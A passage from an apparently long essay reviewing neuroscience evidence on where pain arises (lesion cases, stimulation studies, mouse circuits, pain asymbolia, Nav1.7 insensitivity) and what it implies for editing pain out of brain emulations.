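If the pain matrix responds to salience, it should respond to a sharp jab even in people who feel no pain. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, scanned two people with an inherited inability to feel pain and four others of similar age. The two pain-free people had mutations that disable a sodium channel in peripheral neurons, so their nociceptors did not cause pain, but their sense of touch was intact.

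Each person received 24 one-second jabs to the back of the right hand from a tip 0.2 millimeters wide, pressed with about the weight of 47 grams. On a scale of 0 to 10, the pain-free pair rated the sensation's strength at 4.6 on average, and the others at 4.4. The others rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the pain-free pair reported none. Yet the matrix was active in both pain-free people, and Salomons and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, either across the whole matrix or in the thalamus, insula, cingulate cortex or secondary somatosensory cortex.

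The experiment shows that a person can have strong activity throughout these regions without pain. It does not prove that the activity was equal, because a study of only six people could easily have missed a moderate difference. The team compared average activity by region and did not calculate Wager's score, which might have distinguished the groups.

The finding is partly encouraging for emulation. If modelers withheld nociceptive signals but kept touch, the pain matrix should still respond to a jab, and that response would not necessarily mean the method had failed. They would need other evidence that it had worked, because neither activity nor inactivity in the matrix would be a reliable sign.

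### Stimulating the human cortex

Before operating on people with severe epilepsy, doctors sometimes implant electrodes in the brain and pass small currents through them while the patient is awake and can describe the effects. Unlike scanning, this tests whether activity at a given place can start an experience. The Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield mapped much of the cortex this way in the mid-twentieth century and found no area for pain.

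Laure Mazzola, Jean Isnard and colleagues later found that stimulating the cortex rarely caused pain. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* notes that researchers have described pain from electrical stimulation only in the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex. The latter lies in the parietal operculum, a flap of cortex that covers the insula. Researchers have not described it in the primary somatosensory cortex or the cingulate cortex, though both belong to the supposed matrix.

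The result is the best evidence for a privileged site, but it is rather weak. A current is a crude stimulus that excites some neurons and disrupts others, so a region could help to produce pain even if stimulating it doesn't hurt. Pain may also require several regions to be active together. When stimulating the insula does cause pain, activity may spread from there to the regions that actually generate the pain. Modelers could run a cleaner version of the experiment on an emulation by activating chosen neurons and blocking their outputs one by one, but if the emulation could feel, it would feel any pain they caused.

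### A man without the usual pain regions

Stimulating a brain region can suggest that it is enough to start pain, while damage to the region can show whether pain needs it. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a 55-year-old man known as Roger. When he was 28, a viral infection destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, on both sides. He had severe amnesia, but his intelligence and language were normal.

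On four days, the researchers put one of Roger's hands in circulating water at 0°C, after a control test with warm water. A curtain hid the hand, and nobody told him which temperature to expect. He moved a slider to rate how intense the pain was on some trials and how unpleasant it was on others, and he could take his hand out when the pain became intolerable.

Roger lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He rated his pain at the top of the scale in three of the four trials and at 8.7 out of 10 in the other. His heart rate rose, his facial expressions of pain were in the normal range, and he cried out much more than other people. Warm water produced none of these reactions. Feinstein and colleagues concluded that, if anything, the regions he had lost had helped him control pain. This is tentative because the healthy men were 29 years old on average and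 Roger is a single case.

Roger's unpleasantness ratings were as extreme as his intensity ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pain becomes unpleasant in the anterior insula and cingulate cortex. Roger also has no amygdala, so his ratings weaken an older claim that removing the amygdala reduces pain. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* cites the amnesic patient H.M., who did not find even the hottest stimulus in a test painful, and attributes this to the surgery that removed his amygdala. But Feinstein and colleagues note that H.M. may have had damaged peripheral nerves.

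The main difficulty with Roger's case is that his brain may have rewired itself in the 27 years between the infection and the tests, so that surviving regions took over. Feinstein and colleagues reply that if other regions can take over, the lost ones were never necessary. That is true in the long run, but it doesn't show whether Roger could have felt pain the day after the damage. This matters for emulations because modelers silence neurons instantly, leaving no time for rewiring.

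Roger's case applies to some emulations better than others. An emulation whose synapses have fixed strengths cannot rewire, so silencing its insula and cingulate cortex might affect it more than the damage affected Roger. In a more faithful model, synapses change with use, and pain that disappeared after an edit could come back as the emulation ran. Modelers would have to repeat their tests over simulated months or years, or turn off learning and accept a less faithful emulation.

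### The posterior insula or a distributed process?

Electrical stimulation is one of several lines of evidence for a privileged site. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* reports that the insula is the area most often active in fMRI studies of pain. It is also among the earliest regions to respond to a nociceptive stimulus, and its activity tracks both the strength of the stimulus and the amount of pain people report. Salience does not explain all of the evidence. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* reports that finding for an area next to the posterior insula where stimulation sometimes causes pain.

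On the other side, *A Manifesto in Defense of Pain Complexity* points out that nobody has found a cortical column (the small vertical unit that makes up many sensory areas) that responds preferentially to nociceptive stimuli. Neurons that respond to such stimuli are scattered across several areas, and many also respond to the sight of something threatening. Evidence from brain damage supports a single pain site no more clearly. After damage to the insula on one side, some people tolerate more heat before it hurts, and others become more sensitive. Feinstein and colleagues describe some people in whom damage to the posterior insula and parietal operculum causes new, agonizing pain.

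Roger's left hand is the most direct test. Signals from it go mainly to the right half of the brain, where the infection had destroyed the entire insula and damaged the parietal operculum and secondary somatosensory cortex. The left hand still hurt as much as the right. The secondary somatosensory cortex in the left half of his brain survived and might have compensated for the damage on the right. His thalamus, brainstem and primary somatosensory cortex were also largely intact.

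The evidence best fits a distributed process that the posterior insula and its neighbor can trigger more easily than other parts of the cortex can. Some parts of the brain may contribute more to this process than others, and Roger's case is compatible with a crucial stage in the brainstem or thalamus. But the posterior insula looks like a poor target for silencing, because pain can survive without it and the edit would imitate an injury that sometimes causes pain.

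### Pain neurons in the mouse brainstem and thalamus

Recent work in mice has targeted smaller groups of neurons, identified by the genes they use. *Thalamic CGRP neurons define a spinothalamic pathway for affective pain* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines thalamic neurons that make the signaling molecule CGRP. These neurons receive signals from the spinal cord and connect to the amygdala. The Salk Institute reports that when the researchers silenced them, the mice still reacted to mildly painful heat and pressure but did not learn to fear or avoid the situation. When the researchers activated the neurons without a painful stimulus, the mice seemed distressed and avoided the place where this had happened.

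This casts more doubt on the textbook division. Chen's team found that one spinothalamic route contributes little to pain behavior, and Kang's team found that another contributes to functions the textbooks assign to the spinoparabrachial route. An instruction to "silence the spinothalamic tract" is therefore too vague for a modeler to follow. There are also other routes. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *A spinoreticular pathway mediates nocifensive responses to noxious mechanical stimuli*, describe spinal neurons that carry signals about harmful pressure to the parabrachial nucleus and to another brainstem area, the lateral reticular nucleus.

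The parabrachial nucleus is the strongest candidate for a bottleneck. Mice without its CGRP neurons react less to harmful heat and do not learn to avoid places where they were hurt, according to *Calcitonin Gene‐Related Peptide (CGRP)‐Expressing Neurons in the External Lateral Parabrachial Area*. In that paper's experiments, mice lost almost no sleep to a painful stimulus when these neurons had been deleted or silenced. But mice without them still react to harmful heat, and the neurons also respond to many threats other than injury, so silencing them would dull an emulated mouse's response to other dangers.

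Lasting pain involves partly different cells. Penn Today describes work by Nitsan Goldstein, J. Nicholas Betley and colleagues on parabrachial neurons that carry the Y1 receptor. These neurons fired briefly during a short pain and steadily during a long one, and the steady firing continued even after outward signs of pain had faded. An emulated mouse that had stopped limping might therefore still be in pain. The neurons were scattered among many cell types, though the team had expected them to form one or two. A modeler probably could not identify them by shape or position and would need a map of which cells have the receptor.

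*Parabrachial bombesin receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain* describes another group of parabrachial neurons, which have the receptor Brs3. These neurons hardly respond to heat in healthy mice, but in mice with inflammation or nerve injury they become active and increase sensitivity to heat. A modeler who looked for pain neurons by pinching a healthy emulated mouse would miss them.

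Silencing a whole neuron may be too coarse a way to remove pain, even if it is the right neuron. *Differential utilization of PACAP and glutamate in parabrachial neurons* (Singh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of disrupting these two chemical messengers, which neurons in one part of the parabrachial nucleus release. The effects differed between pain after nerve injury, pain from inflammation and the loss of appetite that follows stress. Holding such a neuron at rest would remove all of its messengers. A model that treats each synapse as a single number could not remove one messenger and keep the other.

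Silencing neurons can also increase pain. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A molecularly defined basalo-prefrontal-thalamic circuit regulates sensory and affective dimensions of pain*, studied neurons that run from the front of the cortex to the thalamus in male mice. These neurons become less active during pain. Silencing them made the mice more sensitive to pain, and activating them relieved it. The effect of an edit can also depend on the animal's condition. Zhou (2026), in *Two parallel lateral hypothalamic GABAergic projections differentially modulate pain and anxiety*, found that inhibiting one pathway from the hypothalamus to the thalamus reduced pain and anxiety, but only in mice with nerve injuries.

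### Choosing where to silence

In a complete emulation of a mouse, including its spinal cord, the best single place to silence would be the projection neurons in the anterolateral tract, before their signals divide among the brainstem and thalamus. Evidence from mice supports this choice, and in people, damage to this tract removes pain on the opposite side of the body. Silencing these neurons would also remove the sense of temperature, and it would stop only pain that starts with a signal from the body below the silenced point. Signals from the face enter the brain by a separate nerve, which would need its own edit.

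*Neuroanatomy of spinal nociception and pain in dogs and cats* warns that damage to the spinothalamic tract may itself lead to neuropathic pain later, the kind that results from harm to the nervous system. Silencing a neuron in software causes no inflammation or scarring, but the neurons it used to excite still lose its input. If the emulation includes the mechanisms by which neurons adapt to such a loss, the same pain might develop.

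In an emulation of the brain alone, modelers would get much the same result by leaving the incoming fibers inactive. To also prevent pain that begins inside the brain, they would have to silence several groups of neurons at once, probably including the parabrachial neurons and the thalamic CGRP neurons. There is little evidence for that combination. Researchers usually test these groups one at a time and judge the results by licking, flinching and avoidance, which don't directly show what a mouse feels.

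Mouse results may not apply to an emulated person either. According to the review of dogs and cats, the spinothalamic tract is the most important nociceptive tract in humans, whereas the parabrachial route dominated in Chen's mice. A human emulation could at least say whether something hurt, unless the edit had damaged its ability to notice or report pain.

Finding the right combination by trial and error would be quick in software, but the trials might cause pain. Ten candidate groups can be silenced in 1,024 combinations, and testing each one means injuring an emulation that researchers should treat like a living mouse under Sandberg's precautionary principle. They could reduce the harm by starting with all ten groups silenced and restoring them one at a time, using mild stimuli and stopping when signs of distress appeared. They would still need to know which signs are reliable, and activity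 in the pain matrix is not a reliable sign.

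## Can the unpleasantness of pain be removed while the sensation stays?

In people, pain can become much less unpleasant while the sensation remains, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove all of the unpleasantness. Removing only the unpleasantness from an emulation's pain would have a practical advantage over silencing nociceptive signals in the spinal cord, because an emulated mouse that felt a pinch but didn't mind it might still pull its tail away and go on behaving much like the original. Evidence that the sensory and affective components of pain can partly separate comes from patients with brain damage, hypnotized volunteers, rodents and people who had surgery for chronic pain, but it doesn't show which edit to an emulation would be safe.

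### Patients who feel pain but do not mind it

In August 1927, a 73-year-old shop assistant known as Anna H. entered a university clinic in Vienna after an apparent stroke. She had trouble speaking and making deliberate movements. Jahn and Steinberg (2020) recount in *Die Schmerzasymbolie* how her doctors pricked, struck and pinched her all over her body, held a flame to her finger and burned a magnesium wire in front of her eyes. She noticed all of this and agreed that it hurt, but never tried to get away. She thanked the doctors, and lifted her skirt to offer them a spot on her thigh that they had already pricked. She stayed friendly when they threatened her with a knife and a hammer, and she injured herself with a needle and tweezers, apparently out of curiosity.

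Paul Schilder, a physician at the clinic, and his student Erwin Stengel published her case in 1928 and named the condition pain asymbolia. "Asymbolia" was then a general term for failing to connect a word or sensation with its meaning, as Klein and Duval (2023) explain in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome*. By 1930 Schilder had collected 11 cases and thought the condition common. Yet *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases. Schilder may have diagnosed it too readily, or doctors may now overlook it.

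Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, described six more patients, chosen by stricter criteria. The patients had to be alert and cooperative, have no dementia, confusion or psychiatric history, and perceive pain normally but react weakly or not at all to painful stimuli anywhere on the body. The doctors tested them with pinpricks, heat, heavy pressure and hard squeezes of the calf. None of the patients got angry, and some laughed. They didn't react properly to threatening gestures either, and five of the six ignored spoken threats. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, the patients seemed unconcerned about their condition and unable to learn to protect themselves.

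The team gave three of the patients electric shocks of increasing strength. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reports that these patients first called the shocks painful at 5.1 milliamperes on average, compared with 3.9 for five control subjects. With so few people, that difference may mean little. But the gap between the shock they first called painful and the one they called intolerable was over 600% greater for the patients than for the controls.

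All six had damage to the insula, four in the left half of the brain and two in the right. Because signals from each hand go mainly to the opposite half, one-sided damage could not have blocked the signals from both hands. The damage must have disrupted some later process that serves the whole body. A modeler who wanted to copy the effect would need to know which process.

The insula may not be the crucial site. Feinstein and colleagues point out that the damage often extended into neighboring areas, and that no later study has reproduced the finding. Their patient, Roger, still found pain extremely unpleasant without his insula, but he had lived with the damage for decades and may have adapted. Berthier's team tested people soon after their strokes, and asymbolia sometimes fades, so an edit that imitated the damage might work only in a short run of the emulation.

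### What do people with asymbolia lack?

Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* made asymbolia famous among philosophers. Grahek argued that pain has a sensory component and an affective one, and that people with asymbolia have only the sensory component. On this account, damage to the posterior insula disconnects the sensory areas from the limbic system, a group of regions involved in emotion. If Grahek was right, asymbolia shows that the unpleasantness of pain can be removed while the sensation stays, as modelers want.

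But Grahek's account does not easily explain why the patients ignore other dangers. One of Stengel's later patients was almost run over by a truck, although he recognized its horn. People who have never felt pain still try to avoid injury, so a lack of unpleasant pain cannot be the whole explanation. Colin Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. In his theory, a pain is a command from the body, such as "keep weight off this ankle". An asymbolic receives the command but ignores it, like someone who hears a police officer shout "Stop!" and assumes the order is meant for somebody else.

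Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, accepts that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies but doubts that their pain would still be unpleasant. If it were, they should say so and grimace, but Berthier's patients did neither. Bain proposes that a pain is unpleasant because it represents damage to the body as bad, and that damage can seem bad in this way only to someone who cares about their body. He imagines two people who see that a falling rock will break a vase, and only the one who cares about the vase feels fear.

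Bain's account explains more of the behavior than either rival, but it does not easily explain thirst. Schilder and Stengel reported that thirst still led their patient to drink, which is odd if she had stopped caring about her body. Bain suggests that people have separate kinds of care, one for avoiding damage and one for meeting the body's needs, and that asymbolics lose only the first. This fits the facts but has little independent support. Frédérique de Vignemont has offered other counterexamples to the link between pain and bodily care, but Klein (2017) considers them weak in *Pain, care, and the body*.

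Suppose modelers gave an emulated person the same lesion and then burned the emulated hand. The competing accounts lead to different predictions:

| Account | What the emulation would feel | Would it dodge a truck? |
|---|---|---|
| Grahek | The sensation of pain, without unpleasantness | Probably |
| Klein | Pain that it no longer acts on | No |
| Bain | A sensation of bodily damage that does not seem bad | No |
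| Griffith and Kind | Uncertain, possibly no pain at all | Uncertain |

The truck would help distinguish Grahek's account from Klein's and Bain's, but not Klein's from Bain's. The difference between those two matters a great deal morally. As Bain interprets Klein, the emulation's pain would be as unpleasant as before but would not motivate it to act. That would be terrible, because the suffering would continue after most outward signs of it had disappeared. Griffith and Kind instead interpret Klein as separating pain from suffering, with suffering being a further reaction to the body's command. On their interpretation, the emulation might not suffer. Modelers could ask an emulated person, but not an emulated mouse, whether the burn was unpleasant.

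### Is it pain at all?

Griffith and Kind doubt that the case reports of asymbolia show pain without unpleasantness. Some patients said that a pinprick hurt, but two patients in a 1948 report repeatedly denied it, even when the needle drew blood. Anna H. said that a prick hurt but that she didn't know what it was, and wondered if the trouble was in her heart. Most of the patients also had trouble producing or understanding language. Bain notes that Berthier's patients had normal changes in heart rate and sweating, whereas Jahn and Steinberg report that Anna H.'s heart rate and pupils did not react as expected. Griffith and Kind suspect that asymbolia is a symptom of several different disorders, just as people can be mute for unrelated reasons.

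They also object that if pain by definition includes unpleasantness, an experience without it cannot be pain. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that pain may be like a biological species, whose members usually share certain features but don't need all of them. For example, a person without kidneys is still human. This dispute matters little for emulations, since modelers want to prevent the unpleasantness, whatever the remaining experience is called.

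The doubts about the patients' reports matter more. Duval and Klein answer that some patients had no language disorder and still described pain, and that one well-documented case can be enough to show that two functions separate. Patients who never called anything painful may have had a different condition. Duval and Klein also point to milder and more common experiences. Some patients given morphine say that their pain persists but no longer bothers them. By some estimates, as many as 70% of people have at least one episode of depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from oneself. Klein and Duval recount that one patient with this feeling, seen by the French psychologist Pierre Janet, described "a pain that did not reach the soul".

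This is a reasonable defense of the idea that the sensation of pain can be separated from its unpleasantness, but it is a much weaker reason for a modeler to copy the lesion of a patient with pain asymbolia. The damage in the reported cases was often large and varied from patient to patient. Also, an emulated person who lost language along with the unpleasantness could not reliably confirm that the edit had worked.

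Behavior can also suggest pain that a person doesn't feel. *Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with epilepsy whose seizures made them act as if in pain, although they reported none. An emulated person who grimaced after an edit might therefore feel no pain.

### Changing unpleasantness by hypnosis

Hypnosis separates the unpleasantness from the sensation more cleanly, and in people with healthy brains. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Pierre Rainville and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains while they held their left hands in painfully hot water at 47°C or neutral water at 35°C. During some of the hot-water scans, a hypnotist suggested that the pain would feel more unpleasant, and during others that it would feel less so.

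The suggestions changed how unpleasant the volunteers found the pain but not how intense. The anterior cingulate cortex responded more strongly to the hot water after suggestions of greater unpleasantness, and its activity rose and fell with the volunteers' ratings. Activity in the primary somatosensory cortex did not change significantly. In a later experiment, reported in *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, the researchers made suggestions about intensity instead, and the clear change was in the primary somatosensory cortex.

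Rainville (1998), in *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation*, reports that lowering pain's intensity through hypnotic suggestion also lowered its unpleasantness, but suggestions about unpleasantness left intensity almost unchanged. Weakening the sensory signal in an emulation might therefore also reduce unpleasantness.

The review *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* describes one of these scanning studies as having only eight participants, all highly hypnotizable. Such people might adjust their ratings to suit the hypnotist, though compliance alone doesn't readily explain why different suggestions affected different brain regions. The scans also show only a correlation, so the cingulate cortex might produce the unpleasantness or might respond to unpleasantness that arises elsewhere. And the suggestions reduced the unpleasantness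 without abolishing it.

### Unpleasantness without a recognizable sensation

*Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner et al., 1999) describes a 57-year-old man with the opposite problem to asymbolia. A stroke had damaged the primary somatosensory cortex on the right side of his brain. The researchers tested him with brief pulses of heat from a laser. On his right hand, pulses of 200 millijoules were enough to cause pain. On his left hand, even 600 millijoules caused no sensation that he recognized as pain, but above 350 millijoules he had a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and wanted to avoid it. He could not say what kind of feeling it was, and rejected words such as "hot", "burning" and "pain" when the researchers suggested them.

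If unpleasantness can survive without the sensation, the somatosensory cortex is one of the worst places to silence. An emulated person edited there might truthfully deny being in pain and still be suffering. The evidence is only one case, however, and Duval and Klein note that many readers think the man had pain that he could not locate. Even if those readers are right, silencing this area would fail to prevent suffering. The case also limits what we can conclude from hypnosis, because weakening the sensory component may reduce unpleasantness in a healthy brain but not in one that has lost part of its sensory cortex.

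### Cingulate lesions in rats and amygdala silencing in mice

Animal experiments can test whether a brain region is necessary for pain to be unpleasant, but researchers have to infer the unpleasantness from behavior. Johansen, Fields and Manning (*The affective component of pain in rodents*, 2001) injected formalin, an irritant, into a hind paw of rats while they were in a particular compartment. Normal rats later avoided that compartment. Rats with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex avoided it less, although they had reacted to the injection as much as the others. Damage farther back in the cingulate cortex did not have this effect.

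The rats with cingulate damage could still learn to avoid a place where they had received an unpleasant drug, so they had not lost the ability to learn in general. They reacted normally to the injury and showed less aversion afterward, which resembles what a modeler would want. But the cingulate cortex might not make pain unpleasant. It might send a signal that teaches the animal to avoid places where it was hurt. In that case, the rats could have suffered just as much during the injection and learned less from it.

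The test would not work in every emulation. An emulated rat whose synapses have fixed strengths may be unable to learn where it was hurt, and would then fail to avoid the compartment even if it had suffered.

Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, made a much narrower change in mice. They mounted tiny microscopes on the animals' heads to watch neurons in the basolateral amygdala, a part of the amygdala that helps attach good or bad value to events, and found a scattered group that responded to harmful heat, cold and pinpricks. They then used an engineered receptor to silence the neurons that had been active during a painful stimulus.

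With these neurons silenced, the mice still pulled a paw away from a painful stimulus, but spent less time licking it and trying to escape. The silencing also reduced licking and escape attempts in mice with nerve injuries, which can make even a light touch painful. It did not noticeably change the mice's anxiety or interest in rewards. Researchers could use licking and escape attempts as signs of unpleasantness even in an emulation that cannot learn, because these reactions, unlike avoidance of a compartment, can be measured immediately.

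This experiment is the most useful model for a narrow edit. It shows that researchers can reduce the reactions usually linked to unpleasantness without destroying a whole brain region or eliminating withdrawal. To repeat it in an emulation, modelers would have to know which amygdala neurons respond to painful stimuli. They could find out by hurting the emulation while recording from its amygdala, but it would be better to use recordings from the original mouse, if researchers had made them before mapping its brain.

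Roger's case is less encouraging, since he still suffered without an amygdala. The mice may have lost brain activity that strongly influences licking and escape, while other regions still made the pain feel bad. An emulation with an inactive amygdala could therefore still feel unpleasantness.

### Cingulotomy for chronic pain

Surgeons have long tried to make chronic pain less distressing with cingulotomy, an operation that destroys a small area of the cingulate cortex on each side of the brain, usually with a heated probe. They generally reserve it for people whom other treatments haven't helped. Afterward, some patients say the pain is still there but bothers them less.

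*Bilateral anterior cingulotomy for chronic noncancer pain* (Wilkinson, Davidson and Davidson, 1999) reports on 23 patients who had 28 operations. Of the 18 patients followed long-term, 72% reported less pain and 55% no longer took opioids. Only 56% thought the operation had helped, and 28% had returned to work or their usual activities. *Anterior Cingulotomy for the Treatment of Chronic Intractable Pain* (Sharim and Pouratian, 2016), a review of earlier studies, found that more than 60% of patients had significant relief, both soon after surgery and a year later. These figures are hard to interpret because the studies had no comparison groups that received sham surgery. Pain can also return within months, and some patients have a second operation.

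Cingulotomy can also reduce initiative. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues found that patients produced fewer responses on tasks that required them to start actions on their own (*Alteration of intention and self-initiated action associated with bilateral anterior cingulotomy*, 1999). This complicates any test of the same edit in an emulated animal. A mouse that stopped tending an injured paw might be in less distress, or it might be less likely to start any action. Modelers would need to check whether it also explored, groomed and looked for food less often.

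The operation might do little for brief pain. Lobotomy, an older operation that cut connections in the frontal lobes, also left some patients with chronic pain that they said they no longer minded. But Bain notes that these patients still winced and pulled away from new painful stimuli, which suggests that lobotomy had reduced their anxiety about lasting pain more than its unpleasantness. *Pain Perception and Modulation* summarizes studies of brain damage and concludes that cingulate damage does reduce the affective component of pain while sparing the sensory one, but Roger's case does not fit that conclusion.

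Silencing the cingulate cortex in an emulation would avoid the risks of surgery, and modelers could reverse the edit immediately. But if silencing it relieves only some of the unpleasantness in people, the same should be true in a faithful emulation.

### Shriver's proposal for livestock

The closest precedent for deliberately removing the affective component of pain from animals is Shriver's (2009) proposal, in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, to replace factory-farmed animals with ones genetically engineered to suffer less. He argues that moral persuasion has not stopped the suffering, since factory farms cause more of it now than when Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* launched the modern vegetarian movement. His proposal relies on evidence that the sensory and affective components of pain depend on different brain areas.

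In a 2010 opinion article for The New York Times, Shriver cited mice that lacked the gene for a peptide found in the anterior cingulate cortex. They were normally sensitive to heat and pressure but did not avoid places where they had been hurt. He thought scientists could probably do the same in pigs and cows because mammals' brains are so similar. As with the rat experiment, this evidence supports the proposal only to the extent that avoidance measures unpleasantness.

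New Scientist's coverage of the proposal raised the objection that animals without pain would injure themselves. Kazez (2009), in *Knock Out Meat*, likewise warns against removing pain completely. Shriver answers that removing only the affective component would leave the animals able to detect injury and pull away. But Berthier's patients with asymbolia detected painful stimuli and did not withdraw, and some seriously injured themselves. The engineered mice did withdraw, so the outcome may depend on how the unpleasantness is removed. The problem is less serious for emulations, since modelers can restore a damaged virtual body.

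Other critics think the proposal would make cruelty easier. In a letter reprinted in *Letters on Shriver* (Kazez, 2010), some feared that farmers would treat the altered animals barbarically. Shriver compares the proposal with existing factory farming and argues that, if society will not abolish these farms, reducing the suffering in them is better than doing nothing. He also argues that the engineering would not introduce new wrongs under other ethical theories.

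The same objection may be stronger for emulations because they are easy to copy. If an edit removed 95% of the suffering in each experiment, but a laboratory considered the problem solved and ran 100 times as many experiments, the total suffering would be five times what it was before. The laboratory could avoid this by limiting the number of experiments as if the edit had not worked.

Faunalytics' *Pain-Free Animals* objects that Shriver's approach ignores mental anguish. This is a good reason not to describe such animals as free of suffering, but it doesn't justify leaving them in pain. Singer gave the idea lukewarm support and, as quoted in The Rumpus' *Livestock Without Pain* (2009), pointed out that intensive farming has other flaws besides cruelty. Much of that complaint concerns environmental damage, which has no close parallel for emulated mice in a laboratory.

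Derbyshire (2009) rejects the proposal in *Why we shouldn't create pain-free animals*, arguing that it exaggerates how similar humans and animals are. A reader who agreed would see little need to protect an emulated mouse either, but Sandberg's precautionary principle would still protect it.

People who oppose animal experiments might not welcome a painless emulation. In a survey described in a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, vegetarians and members of animal protection groups strongly opposed creating pain-free animals for laboratories. With an emulated mouse, nobody has to breed or kill another mouse for each experiment. But critics who think it is wrong to alter an animal so that people can go on hurting it could object to the emulation for the same reason.

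## What do people born unable to feel pain show?

A few people are born unable to feel pain from injury, yet they think, move and sense touch much as others do. Their condition, congenital insensitivity to pain, is the closest natural counterpart to withholding nociceptive signals from an emulation. They show that a mind can develop without those signals, although their bodies are often badly damaged. They are a poorer guide to the effects of withholding the signals from an emulation of an ordinary adult, whose brain has processed pain for decades.

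### How a sodium channel helps nociceptors fire

A neuron fires when sodium rushes in through channels that open as the voltage across its membrane rises. These channels come in nine versions, Nav1.1 to Nav1.9. *Sensory neuron sodium channels as pain targets* reports high levels of Nav1.7, Nav1.8 and Nav1.9 in the neurons that carry signals from the body to the spinal cord.

When a cook grabs a hot pan, the voltage in a nociceptor's ending rises fairly slowly. Many sodium channels shut down during a slow rise before they can open. The Nav1.7 channel shuts down more slowly, so it can still open, let in sodium and push the voltage toward the threshold for a spike. Nav1.8 then carries much of the current in the spike.

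A model that includes ion channels can represent Nav1.7 with an equation like this:

I = g × p × (V − E)

I is the current through the cell's Nav1.7 channels, g is the most they can conduct, and p is the fraction of them that are open. V is the voltage across the membrane, and E, about +64 mV, is the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing in. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) measured how the channel opens as the voltage rises. On its fitted curve, p is about 11% at −38 mV and 50% at −28 mV. Sodium entering the cell raises the voltage, which opens more channels and lets in more sodium. To remove the channel, a modeler would set g to zero.

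McDermott, Weir and colleagues grew nociceptors from the cells of two people who lacked working Nav1.7 (*Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*, 2019). These neurons needed an average of 149 picoamperes of current to fire, compared with 102 for neurons from healthy people. When the researchers repaired one copy of the gene in one patient's cells, the average fell from 143 to 97.

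An integrate-and-fire model has no ion channels to remove, so a modeler could only make its nociceptors harder to excite. If they needed 50% more current to fire, as these cells did, the signal from a bad burn would still get through. But people without Nav1.7 don't feel bad burns either, so lacking the channel must have other effects.

### Families who had never felt pain

Cox and colleagues began with a ten-year-old boy in northern Pakistan who performed in the street, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house, before the researchers could examine him. They then studied six children, aged 4 to 14, from three families in the same region. None had ever felt pain in any part of the body.

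The children could feel touch, warmth, cold, tickling, pressure and the position of their limbs. When a doctor squeezed an Achilles tendon or drew blood, they felt it but did not find it painful or unpleasant. Patients with pain asymbolia often say that a pinprick hurts, but these children did not know what pain was. The older ones had learned when other people expect pain, and acted hurt after football tackles.

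Each family had a different mutation in SCN9A, the gene for Nav1.7, and each mutation cut the protein short. Cox and colleagues put the mutant genes into cultured kidney cells and found no more current than in cells without the channel. Because so many pathways contribute to pain, they were surprised that losing one gene could abolish it. *Loss-of-function mutations in the Nav1.7 gene underlie congenital indifference to pain* (2007) reported ten SCN9A mutations in nine more families of seven nationalities. Researchers have since identified over 30 mutations that disable the channel, according to *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function*.

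Later tests showed that people without Nav1.7 lack more than pain. None of the three people McDermott and colleagues examined could smell or feel itch from histamine applied to their skin. They were also worse than other people at detecting warmth and, to a lesser extent, cold. *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans* (MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues, 2021) attributes the loss of smell to Nav1.7 being the only sodium channel in the endings of the neurons that carry smell to the brain. Setting g to zero everywhere would therefore remove smell too, but a modeler could avoid this by changing only the nociceptors.

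### Injuries and early deaths

All six children had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had broken bones or bone infections that their families discovered only because a child was limping or not using a limb. The damage accumulates with age. McDermott's three participants, aged 31 to 44, had all had painless fractures, and two had joint replacements. All three had Charcot joints, which break down after repeated unnoticed injuries. *Sodium channels Nav1.7, Nav1.8 and pain* (Iseppon, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that everyone born without Nav1.7 has such joints by their teens.

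There is much less evidence on mortality. Cox and colleagues knew of no increase in early deaths in the families, but the people they examined were all children, and the death of the boy who jumped off the roof shows how the condition can kill. The researchers attribute such accidents partly to a failure to learn which actions are dangerous.

An emulation of an ordinary adult would be less likely to have that problem, because it would remember that hot pans burn. An emulated newborn mouse would have to learn what to avoid without ever being hurt.

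### Other genetic routes to insensitivity

| Cause | Effect on pain signals | Nearest edit to an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Nav1.7 | Nociceptors fire less readily, pass on less of the signal, or both | Set the channel's conductance to zero |
| Disabled NTRK1 | Nociceptors fail to develop | Delete the nociceptors |
| Overactive Nav1.9 | Nociceptors stay partly excited and cannot produce spikes | Increase the channel's conductance |
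| FAAH-OUT deletion | High levels of a cannabis-like molecule reduce pain | Simulate the molecule's effects at its receptors |

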